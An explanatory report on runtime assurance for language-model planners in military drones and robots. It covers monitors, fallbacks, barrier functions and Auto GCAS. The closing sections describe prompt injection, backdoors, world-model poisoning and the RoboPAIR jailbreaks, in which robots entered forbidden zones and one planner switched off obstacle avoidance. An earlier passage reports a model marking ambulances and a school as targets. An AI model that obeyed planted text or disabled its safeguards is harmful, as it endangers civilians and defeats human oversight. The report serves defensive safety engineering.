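# Runtime assurance for autonomous systems planned by language models in contested environments

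## Language-model planners in drones and robots

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. In some military drones and ground robots under development, a language model reads an order in ordinary words and works out which vehicle should do what, and when. Language models make mistakes that nobody can fully predict, and an enemy has good reason to provoke them. One safeguard is runtime assurance, in which a trusted component checks each action the model proposes while the system is running and overrides any that fail the check. How well this works depends on how the underlying system operates, what the model decides within it, and what an enemy can do to the system.

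The language model in these systems is the planner, which turns orders and reports into a sequence of actions. Conventional software, called the controller, carries out each action by steering, braking and avoiding obstacles.

### From a sentence to the motors

An invented order shows how the two fit together. A commander says: "Search the tree line north of the bridge with two drones, keep clear of the village, and report by 14:00." Speech recognition turns this into text. The planner receives the text together with a map, a list of the vehicles at hand and a description of the commands that each vehicle accepts. For the first drone it then writes something like this:

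```
{"vehicle": "drone_1", "action": "search_area",
 "area": "treeline_west", "altitude_m": 60,
 "avoid": ["village"], "report_by": "14:00"}
```

A second instruction sends the other drone to the eastern half. The instructions are in JSON, a text format of named fields and values that ordinary software can read without interpreting a sentence. The American start-up Scout AI says its planner, Fury Orchestrator, works in much the same way, with the model reading each vehicle's documentation and writing JSON instructions in that vehicle's own command format, without changing the flight controllers.

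From here on the work is conventional. The controller turns the area and altitude into a route, estimates the drone's position, compares it with the planned position, and computes the thrust needed to correct the difference. The motors change speed, the drone moves, and the loop repeats many times a second. This layer can be sophisticated. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026), an open-source package for flying and legged robots, combines path planning and safety functions with navigation that works without satellite positioning.

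Good control protects against crashes, but nothing in this loop checks whether the planner interpreted the order correctly. If the planner leaves out the "avoid" field, the drone will fly over the village smoothly and at the right height, unless somebody has separately loaded the village as a forbidden zone.

A language model is useful as a planner because it accepts an order as a commander would give it to a subordinate. Programs have been able to divide an area among several vehicles, or find the most efficient assignment of tasks, for decades, but they need a trained person to enter their input in a fixed form. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, wants planners that accept plain language. In the launch notice for a contest, DIU (2026) quotes Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who asked for orders to be given in plain language that expresses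 effects, constraints, timing and priorities, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

The military's other motive is manpower. The Pentagon wants any service member to be able to do what now takes a specially trained remote pilot for each vehicle, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The vehicles also come from different makers, which Defense One (2026) treats as the central difficulty of the prize contest. In academic work with a similar aim, *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) uses a flight simulator to explore how people without programming skills could give drones complex tasks.

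The planner should also help when the plan fails. Suppose the second drone goes down at 13:40. The planner reads the loss report, reassigns the eastern half to the first drone and, if it works well, warns the commander that the search will run past 14:00. A fixed script could do this only if its author had foreseen the case.

Designers normally keep the planner out of flight control and collision avoidance. The first reason is that it is too slow for these jobs, though it is fast enough for tasks such as dividing up a search area. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the instruction above takes roughly 60 of them. NVIDIA, the maker of the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small on-board computer, reports that it runs a model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) at 9 tokens a second. At that rate the instruction would take almost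 seven seconds, in which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 100 metres. For the larger Jetson Thor, NVIDIA reports 52 tokens a second with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which cuts the delay to a little over a second and the distance to about 17 metres. These delays do not include the time the model needs to read its input or to reason before it answers.

The other reason for this division of labour is reliability. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the evaluation company Andon Labs recently asked 15 language models to solve five sub-tasks of finding and following a person in an office with a small drone: building a 3D model of the rooms, locating the drone, navigating, detecting the person and following them. The models had to supply working software for each sub-task, which Andon Labs compared with algorithms its own staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude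 Fable 5, the best of the 15, beat that baseline on four of the five sub-tasks in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on average on only three. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline did, but it also flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway, because errors in its 3D model carried over into navigation. Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5, but Andon Labs ran the tests and did not share the benchmark with Anthropic. The tests involved slow flight, one floor plan and no enemy, so the failure rate outdoors and under attack could well be higher. However, successive models improved quickly, and the case for the division of labour rests on present performance, so it may weaken.

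Limits on the use of language models with weapons are a matter of policy rather than technical necessity. According to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), one contest entry uses OpenAI's open model. People familiar with the plan told reporters that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. Several defence officials wanted the same restriction for generative AI in general, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Yet the later phases of the contest include finding targets and eventually engaging them.

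A November 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI supports the officials' caution. The firm showed current models battlefield images and asked them to mark military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances and medical staff, and that in real satellite photographs it marked a school beside a military compound in 69 per cent of responses. OpenAI's three models never marked the school, which shows how much the choice of model matters. The results do not transfer directly to a fielded system, because these were general-purpose models answering a bare request, without the retraining or restrictions that a weapons maker might add.

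### What an opponent does to the system

A contested environment is a setting in which an opponent deliberately attacks communications, navigation, sensing, data or the vehicles themselves. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research institute GovAI, uses the term more narrowly for places where access to the internet and cloud computing is denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. A denied link carries no data, a degraded link loses some of it, and an intermittent link works only some of the time. An intermittent link can be worse for a planner than no link because reports may arrive late. Without a timestamp, a status report that arrives four minutes late looks like any other, and the planner may send a drone to help a vehicle that has already moved on.

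Ukraine is the main source of experience with drones under jamming. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws partly on interviews with people with experience on the ground, reports that electronic warfare there jams satellite positioning and cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. In response, a growing number of drones are connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Another response is to let the drone finish its flight alone. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Gen. Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, described drones that use computer vision to continue towards a target after losing the link or the satellite signal. Such a drone needs image recognition for the last stretch of its flight, but does not need a language model to interpret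 orders.

Adding a language model gives an opponent another way to attack the system. The planner receives both the commander's order and incoming reports as text, and nothing in the text itself reliably separates instructions from information. An opponent can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model reads and treats as an instruction. The text might be in a forged status message or on a sign in view of a camera, and researchers have made such attacks work against robot planners in experiments. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a research roadmap for drone computing, recommends language interfaces with security controls against both prompt injection and misinterpretation. It allows three to five years for developing them, whereas the Pentagon's contest allowed six months for the entire competition.

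### A large model far away or a small one on board

Designers have to decide where the planner runs because communication links can fail. A large model in a data centre can handle more complicated orders, but the vehicle then depends on a connection that the enemy can jam or exploit. A model on the vehicle works without that connection, but it has to be small, and GovAI expects it to handle fewer kinds of task.

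Memory is the first limit on running a model onboard. The bytes needed to store a model equal its number of parameters times the bits used for each one, divided by eight. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which NVIDIA says is too much for its Jetson Thor once the model's working memory is added. At 8 bits it takes 70 gigabytes and fits, and at 4 bits it takes 35. Using fewer bits loses some accuracy, though NVIDIA puts the usual loss at 8 bits below one per cent. A more capable computer also costs more, and its extra weight and power use reduce a small quadcopter's flight time and payload.

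GovAI finds that general-purpose models do not yet match human drone operators. Small models react quickly but cannot make many of the complex decisions a real battlefield requires. Large models can make such decisions, but they are too slow for much of the work, and their reliability under changing conditions is unproven. GovAI forecasts that, if hardware limits and the trend towards more efficient models hold, it will be at least one to three years before most drones can physically carry systems as capable as today's best. It adds that usefulness in combat will also require progress on speed and on the tasks themselves. The best remote models will presumably have improved by then too, so the gap between remote and on-board planners may not close.

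Steckler similarly concludes that the best object-detection models that run on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and that reasoning models take far too long to decide in battle. He is a research scholar at GovAI, so the two assessments are not independent. Manufacturers are more hopeful. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* quotes a claim, made about a new Jetson Nano, that accurate language models now reach even entry-level devices, though a model that runs on a small computer may still plan badly there.

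GovAI expects militaries to combine approaches, running the most sophisticated autonomy first on remote computers and small numbers of large, expensive vehicles, and simpler autonomy on mass-produced drones. It also expects them to field less robust systems before the problems are solved, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly troops.

An enemy that captures a drone can also capture the model on board. GovAI notes that the leading American companies may refuse to let their models run in combat zones for fear of theft. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem, but the best of them are Chinese, according to GovAI.

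### How far fielding has gone

Scout AI has given the most complete public demonstration of such a system so far. At a military site in central California in early 2026, an operator entered a command into Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on the drones it carried. The smaller models issued commands to the driving and flight-control software. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them found a parked, unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that no human intervened during the sequence. According to the investor-research site Sacra, the large model can run in a secure cloud or on an isolated computer on site, so the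 system combines the two arrangements that GovAI describes. If the link fails, the small models can continue their current tasks, but dividing up the whole mission again seems to require the large one.

Almost everything known about the event comes from the company. NextGenDefense based its account of the strike sequence on company footage, and Jacobs relies largely on the chief executive's statements to *Wired*. Jacobs describes a single strike and does not report the number of attempts, a failure rate, or any attempt to jam the vehicles or feed the planner false text. The test therefore shows that the full sequence from instruction to explosion can work once against a stationary truck, but not how often it would work or what happens when it fails. Scout AI estimated that it needed at least another year of development before deployment. Its co-founder says the software operates under defined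 rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who thinks the military does need such technology, says it is difficult to verify that these models behave reliably and securely.

The Army gave Scout AI and two competitors contracts worth about $15.5 million in total to put their autonomy software on infantry vehicles, with an evaluation by soldiers planned for May 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* lists assessing the reliability of commercial autonomy among the purposes, so the Army still regarded that reliability as an open question.

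The largest public effort is the contest that DIU opened on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's successor to an earlier programme for buying drones in bulk. It offers up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a mixed fleet. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one. One successful submission, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, places OpenAI's model between the human operator and the machines. SpaceX and xAI also entered. Google's proposal was also successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

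The contest has outlasted its planned six months. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) names no winner and says that results will follow when the contest ends. Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. These criteria are sensible, but they don't show outsiders how often an entry misread an order or how it behaved under attack.

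Other trials from 2026 are more advanced in some respects, but reports on them do not mention a language model that reads orders. In September the US Navy passed a mission plan to an uncrewed MQ-20 aircraft, which carried it out. Ceder (2026) describes people assembling the plan. In Wales, eight quadcopters searched for a mock armoured column and made a simulated attack after a human operator approved it, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, which relays a report in *The Telegraph*.

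Outside observers report that actual use lags well behind the announcements. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds real progress in partial autonomy in Ukraine, especially in the air, but calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Steckler reported in August 2026 that systems combining camera images with language-based reasoning were still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

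## Runtime assurance and the conditions of its guarantee

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will turn every order into a safe plan. Under certain conditions, runtime assurance makes such a proof unnecessary. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the trusted component that checks the planner's actions, and the fallback, the trusted action that replaces any action the monitor rejects. They can keep both simple enough to analyse.

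Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe runtime assurance for any system with an unverified part, whether that part is a neural network, complicated control software or a human pilot. They treat the power to change an unsafe command as the method's critical feature. The monitor does not depend on how the untrusted part works, so it gets no harder to verify as that part grows more complex, and engineers can replace the part without verifying the monitor again. This suits language models, whose makers release new versions every few months. However, they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the untrusted part. If a planner kept proposing unsafe actions, the drone would stay in its fallback and never finish the search.

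### How it differs from other safeguards

Runtime verification checks a running system's events against a formal rule and issues a verdict. Suppose a drone enters a village that it is forbidden to enter. A verification monitor without the power to intervene reports the violation when it happens, which is useful to the commander but too late to keep the drone out. A runtime-assurance monitor has to stop the drone at the boundary, so it must predict the violation and have a safe alternative action ready.

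Authors do not always distinguish runtime assurance from runtime verification. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, use "runtime assurance" to mean collecting verdicts as continuous evidence that a swarm of surveillance robots is following its mission policy. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, counts some enforcement as runtime verification. A buyer who reads that a drone has "runtime assurance" therefore needs to ask whether the monitor can override the planner or only report on it.

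A monitor checks the situation the vehicle is actually in, whereas testing before deployment covers only a sample of possible situations. That sample falls far short when the safety target is strict. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation, which counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion, which they relate to flight hours. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of flying. Mathematical proof before deployment avoids sampling but needs a complete model of the software. Ferrando considers that impractical for language models because their internal reasoning is opaque and their makers keep changing them.

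A content filter searches the planner's output for forbidden words or patterns. It catches an instruction to "attack the school", but it cannot detect when an instruction to search the western tree line would take a drone over a village, because that depends on the map, the wind and the drone's position, which are not in the text. Ferrando therefore treats content filtering as only one layer of monitoring, alongside checks on meaning and on likely future behaviour.

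Training a model to behave well makes bad plans rarer but does not rule out any particular plan, and an enemy will look for the inputs that training missed. Training and runtime assurance can work together. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, researchers sometimes put a monitor called a shield between the learner and the machine during training.

### Simplex: a trusted fallback and a switch

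The basic design is the Simplex architecture. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, traces the term "runtime assurance" to a 1999 paper by Lee and colleagues. It credits Sha's 2001 work with the framework in which a simple component keeps a complex one under control. The complex component provides performance and the simple one provides safety, so neither has to be good at both.

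In a Simplex system, an untrusted component and a fallback issue commands side by side, and a switch decides which command reaches the vehicle. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) reduces the switch to one rule. A monitor predicts the system's state one time step ahead, assuming the vehicle carries out the untrusted command. If the predicted state is safe, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, the vehicle receives the fallback's command.

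The guarantee depends on what counts as a safe state. A vehicle that is breaking no rule now may be unable to avoid breaking one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep satisfying it forever. The monitor has to keep the vehicle inside this smaller set, called the recoverable set.

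Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres a second straight towards the boundary of a forbidden area, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the monitor intervenes. During the delay it covers 15 × 0.4 = 6 metres. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, which is 225 ÷ 10 = 22.5 metres. At this speed, the edge of the recoverable set is therefore 6 + 22.5 = 28.5 metres from the boundary, and the monitor must intervene by the time the drone reaches it. If the monitor waited until the drone was 20 metres from the boundary, the drone would cross it at about 9 metres a second with its brakes fully on.

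The distance the drone needs rises steeply with speed, from 14 metres at 10 metres a second to 48 metres at 20 metres a second. The recoverable set therefore consists of combinations of distance and speed, and no single line on the map can represent it.

The 28.5-metre stopping distance also depends on the drone holding its speed during the 0.4 seconds. If the untrusted software could still accelerate the drone at 5 metres per second squared during that time, the drone would cover 6.4 metres and reach 17 metres per second. It would then need another 28.9 metres to stop, for a total of 35.3 metres. A guarantee meant to hold whatever the untrusted software does must be based on the larger distance, unless something else prevents the acceleration.

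### Why a system that starts safe stays safe

The guarantee rests on a short proof by induction, the method of showing that a statement holds at the start and that whenever it holds at one step it also holds at the next. Call the recoverable set S. By definition S has two properties:

- Every state in S obeys the safety rule.
- If the system is in S and uses the fallback, every state it could be in one step later is also in S.

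"Could" covers every disturbance within the limits the engineers assumed, such as gusts up to a given strength. Braking has the second property because if a drone can still stop in time and it brakes, it can still stop in time a moment later.

The monitor allows an action only if every possible next state lies in S, and otherwise it uses the fallback. If the system is in S and the monitor allows the planner's action, the next state is also in S, because the monitor has checked this. If the monitor refuses the action, the fallback keeps the system in S, by the second property. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a system that starts in S never leaves it and, by the first property, never breaks the rule.

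The proof assumes nothing about the planner, so its conclusion holds even if the planner misreads the order, follows an enemy's instructions or produces random text. This is a much stronger claim than a low error rate in tests, but it covers only the rule that the engineers wrote down, not whether the mission succeeds. For example, a drone that hovers until it must land because its monitor refuses every action still meets the guarantee.

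The proof applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee fails when the real system differs significantly from that model. Checking the rule only at intervals leaves a smaller gap, because the vehicle might briefly break the rule between checks. Engineers can close this gap by checking more often or by adding a margin to the rule.

Finding the recoverable set is usually the hard part. For braking in a straight line it takes one formula, but a real aircraft has many more variables than distance and speed. Engineers can compute a set in advance, which leaves little work to do in flight. For complicated vehicles, however, the computation may be impossible or yield a set much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

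The alternative is to simulate the fallback during flight. Before allowing an action, the monitor calculates where the action would put the vehicle and what would happen if the fallback took over from there. It allows the action if the simulated vehicle obeys the rule until it reaches a holding state already known to be safe. For a multicopter, this might be staying still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so engineers use a circle it can keep flying. This method works better in changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

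*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, turns the proof into working software. The programmer supplies an untrusted controller, a safe controller, a safe region and a smaller region well inside it, and the framework generates the switch. At fixed intervals, the switch calculates every state the robot could reach within two intervals, whatever commands it receives. If any of those states lies outside the safe region, the safe controller takes over. Looking two intervals ahead ensures that the safe controller acts at least once before the robot can leave the region. In the paper's sample code the interval is 150 milliseconds, so the switch looks 0.3 seconds ahead.

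Many earlier systems had no principled way to hand control back after an intervention. SOTER returns control to the untrusted controller only when the robot has reached the smaller inner region. From there the robot cannot leave the safe region within two intervals whatever it does, so SOTER will not have to switch back to the cautious controller immediately. A long interval keeps the cautious controller in charge more of the time, while a short one may make the robot alternate between the two controllers.

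Desai and colleagues proved, by an induction like the one above, that any module meeting their conditions keeps the robot in the safe region. Without this protection, a drone flying repeatedly round four points under the PX4 autopilot's standard low-level controller, which is built for speed, overshot and collided with obstacles. A machine-learned controller mostly followed a figure of eight but sometimes strayed dangerously. With SOTER, the drone stayed safe in simulation and in real flights, even after the researchers deliberately put faults into the untrusted software. The case study had fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind and trustworthy position estimates, so it confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold but doesn't show how often they do. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) later brought the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely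 used software platform, and tested it on several robots at once, again in simulation.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Switching to a fallback is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to a car that can intervene only by braking as hard as possible. Near the edge of the recoverable set, the vehicle may also switch rapidly between the two sources of commands. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out moving parts. The other way to intervene is to alter the command just enough to make it safe.

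For this the monitor needs a number that measures how far inside the recoverable set the vehicle is. Call it h. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. For the drone, h can be the distance to the boundary minus the braking distance, if one ignores the reaction delay for simplicity. The monitor then imposes an inequality:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and equals zero when h is zero. The smaller the safety margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. A vehicle that obeys the inequality can approach the edge of the set but cannot cross it. If the vehicle always has an available command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function.

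From the commands that the vehicle can carry out and that satisfy the inequality, the monitor picks the one closest to the command the untrusted component requested, usually by minimising the squared difference. A requested command that already meets both conditions passes unchanged.

In the drone example, let α(h) equal h per second, and suppose the drone is flying at 15 metres per second at each of the following distances from the boundary. At 52.5 metres, the margin h is 30 metres and the monitor permits acceleration of up to 5 metres per second squared. At 37.5 metres it permits no acceleration. At 30 metres it requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, half the maximum, and at 22.5 metres it requires full braking. The monitor therefore slows the drone gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would not have intervened until the last moment and would then have braked hard.

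Hobbs and colleagues simulated both approaches on a simple vehicle of this kind. Both kept it safe, and the barrier method was slightly more cautious because α begins to restrict commands before the edge. They credit the barrier method with smooth output but note that it needs more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chatter among the problems of barrier methods too. Smoothness probably depends a good deal on the implementation. The paper also lists the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem in flight, and prefers Simplex where computing power and time are short. A small drone that already carries a language model has little computing power to spare, which is an argument for the simpler switch.

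The planner's output is a further reason, because a barrier method needs commands that vary continuously, such as speed or acceleration, for "closest" to have a meaning. It could raise an altitude field from 60 metres to 80, but it has no obvious way to find the smallest safe change to an instruction that names the wrong target. For choices of that kind, the monitor can only accept the instruction, refuse it, or replace it with one prepared in advance.

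### A monitor that has saved pilots

The clearest success of runtime assurance in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter aircraft, where the untrusted component is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who lost consciousness while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

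The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if its fallback recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the predicted path meets the margin, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level and a pull at five times the force of gravity, and it ends once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

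Its designers ranked preventing collisions last of their three main aims, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. To find the right moment to intervene, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Drones have no pilot on board, but commanders may well switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting missions.

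The Air Force fielded the system on F-16s in late 2014. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, reports that it saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and the difference may reflect when each page was written. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this type, which killed 24 people, according to figures published by DefenceTalk.

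These numbers come from organisations that built or bought the system, and a count of saves does not show how often it failed to act or acted without need. Even so, each save involved an aircraft that was heading for the ground, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will receive it too.

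### Why a planner is harder to supervise

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy task. The ground does not move, and a map of it fits on board. The harm is physical and easy to define, and one manoeuvre that pilots know from training prevents it in almost every case. Preventing mid-air collisions is only a modestly different task, but it is harder because the system needs information on where other aircraft are and where they are going. AFRL reported that the system for this had passed its flight tests but could not enter service because no suitable data link existed to share that information between aircraft.

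Auto GCAS also depends on its inputs, including satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea. A former instructor cautioned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

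Some rules for a mission planner, like the rule against hitting the ground, define a boundary that a vehicle must not cross. "Keep out of the village" is such a rule once the village is marked on a map. Other rules have no such boundary. Kekatos and colleagues describe a rule against assembling a complete intelligence profile of a protected site, which three drones and a ground vehicle can break together even if each does only what it is permitted to do. There is no recovery manoeuvre for that rule, and no single vehicle's monitor has the information to check it.

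Planners also act on a longer timescale. An instruction to search an area may take twenty minutes to carry out, and by the end the system could be in almost any state. If the monitor required all of those states to be safe, without counting on any further checks, it would reject nearly every instruction. The practical solution is to check at several levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for uncrewed aircraft, with separate monitors for task allocation, waypoints, guidance commands and aircraft stability. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, includes a related arrangement with several fallbacks. In a nested system, the top monitor can reject a search area that overlaps the village when the planner proposes it, while a lower one checks the drone's distance and speed many times a second. The induction proof applies directly to the lower monitor, but it applies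 to the top one only if engineers can define a recoverable state of the mission.

### The five conditions

The conditions on the guarantee all concern the world, the rule, the monitor or the fallback, and none requires the planner to be right. The proof needs each condition for a particular step, so if one fails, the guarantee no longer holds, although the vehicle may still obey the rule by chance.

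1. Disturbances stay within the assumed limits. The monitor checks every next state that its model allows, and the model has to stop somewhere. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, stopping takes 28.1 metres instead of 22.5, and a monitor that acts at 28.5 metres lets the drone fly more than 5 metres into the forbidden area.

2. The rule captures the harm. The proof shows that the system never breaks the rule as written. If the map leaves out half the village, the drone can fly over those houses without ever leaving its recoverable set.

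3. The monitor's picture of the world is accurate within a known error. The proof begins from the state the system is in, but the monitor has only an estimate of it. Engineers can allow for an error of known size by adding it to the margin, so that a drone whose position may be wrong by 3 metres brakes 3 metres earlier. They cannot do this when an error has no known limit.

4. Every relevant action passes through an intact monitor. Security engineers call the first half of this complete mediation. Desai and colleagues need it in a specific form: their theorem holds only while the untrusted software's outputs belong to the set of actions that the analysis covered. If an update gives the planner a new command to release a payload, and that command goes straight to the hardware, the proof says nothing about it.

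5. A fallback exists in time. The induction needs a first state inside the recoverable set, and it needs the fallback to work from every state in that set, including the time it takes to check an action and respond. Braking to a hover meets the need for a while, but the battery drains, so a drone's fallback also has to include somewhere safe to land that it can still reach.

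## How an adversary differs from a fault

The first condition, that disturbances stay within the assumed limits, is easier to meet when the disturbances come from weather than when they come from an enemy. Suppose a drone's route passes 20 metres from a village. On one flight, a gust pushes the drone 10 metres towards the houses. On another, a false satellite-navigation signal makes the drone's calculated position 10 metres farther from the village than its true position, so the controller steers it 10 metres towards the houses to compensate.

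A gust of wind and a false positioning signal can push two drones off their routes to the same place. After the gust, the first drone's position estimate shows the displacement, and the controller steers back. After the false signal, the second drone's estimate puts it exactly on its route, so the controller makes no correction, and a monitor that uses the same estimate will not intervene either.

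Engineers can also estimate how often a gust will be dangerous. Suppose weather records show one gust of that strength in 1,000 flight hours, and the drone spends a hundredth of its time close enough to a village for 10 metres to matter. If the wind and the route are independent, a dangerous gust comes once in 100,000 flight hours. An opponent watching the drone will send the false signal during that hundredth of the flight, and will do it again the next day if it worked, so neither frequency helps to predict how often this will happen. Backup equipment is much less useful against an opponent for the same reason. Two receivers that each fail by chance once in 1,000 flights will fail together once in a million if the causes are independent, but a single false signal can reach both.

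An opponent whose influence stays within the assumed limits gains nothing by choosing when to act, because the induction proof already covers the worst disturbance at the worst moment. But an opponent may be able to exceed some of those limits. Limits that follow from physics still hold, because no hostile message can make a motor exceed its maximum thrust. Limits based on records, such as a finding that position errors almost never exceed 3 metres, may not hold, because nobody was trying to cause larger errors when the records were made.

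### What an opponent can attack

An attacker can reach the planner through any text or visual input it receives. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, sorts the attacks into prompt injection, jailbreaks (which get a model to do what it was trained to refuse) and backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in the model before delivery). A monitor designed to guard only against the planner still works against these attacks, but only for the rules it checks.

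Attacks on sensors are more serious. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, cites work in which false signals to a robot's cameras caused catastrophic failures in perception and action. The monitor works only if its data about the world comes from a source the attack did not reach.

Jamming a link does not affect an onboard monitor that checks only its own vehicle's position and speed, but a monitor that depends on reports from other vehicles can lose the evidence it needs. Kekatos and colleagues allow for an opponent who drops, delays or reorders those reports, or silences a vehicle by jamming it. They assume the opponent cannot forge a vehicle's identity or tamper with the computer that runs the mission monitor.

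An opponent with physical access to the vehicle can defeat runtime assurance entirely, because the monitor is software on a computer in that vehicle. An opponent without access can still destroy a rotor with a shot, which may leave the monitor working but remove the fallback it relies on.

An adversary can also attack more slowly, through the supply of models. Some developers train robots on video from a world model, a program that generates scenes of what a robot might do. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes how slightly altered images can make such a program produce dangerous demonstrations from a harmless request and evade checks on the finished training data. The monitor still works if only the planner learned from that data, but the planner and monitor may both be wrong at the same time if the software that recognises obstacles for the monitor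 came through the same supply chain.

### How often attacks on robot planners succeed

Jailbreaks of robots were highly effective in 2024. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for wordings that get a robot to carry out harmful requests. They tested it on a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and a commercial robot dog running GPT-3.5. They tried each of seven harmful actions five times on each system. Plain requests succeeded 5, 1 and 3 times out of 35 respectively, and RoboPAIR succeeded all 35 times on each system.

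Those models are long out of date, and the attacker had to be able to give the robot commands, which an enemy in the field usually cannot do. The list of harmful actions is still instructive. It included sending the two robots into a forbidden zone, which a monitor with a map and a reliable position could have prevented without judging the wording. The researchers also got the language model to issue a command that switched off the robot dog's obstacle avoidance, which shows that a safeguard cannot reliably constrain a planner that is able to switch it off.

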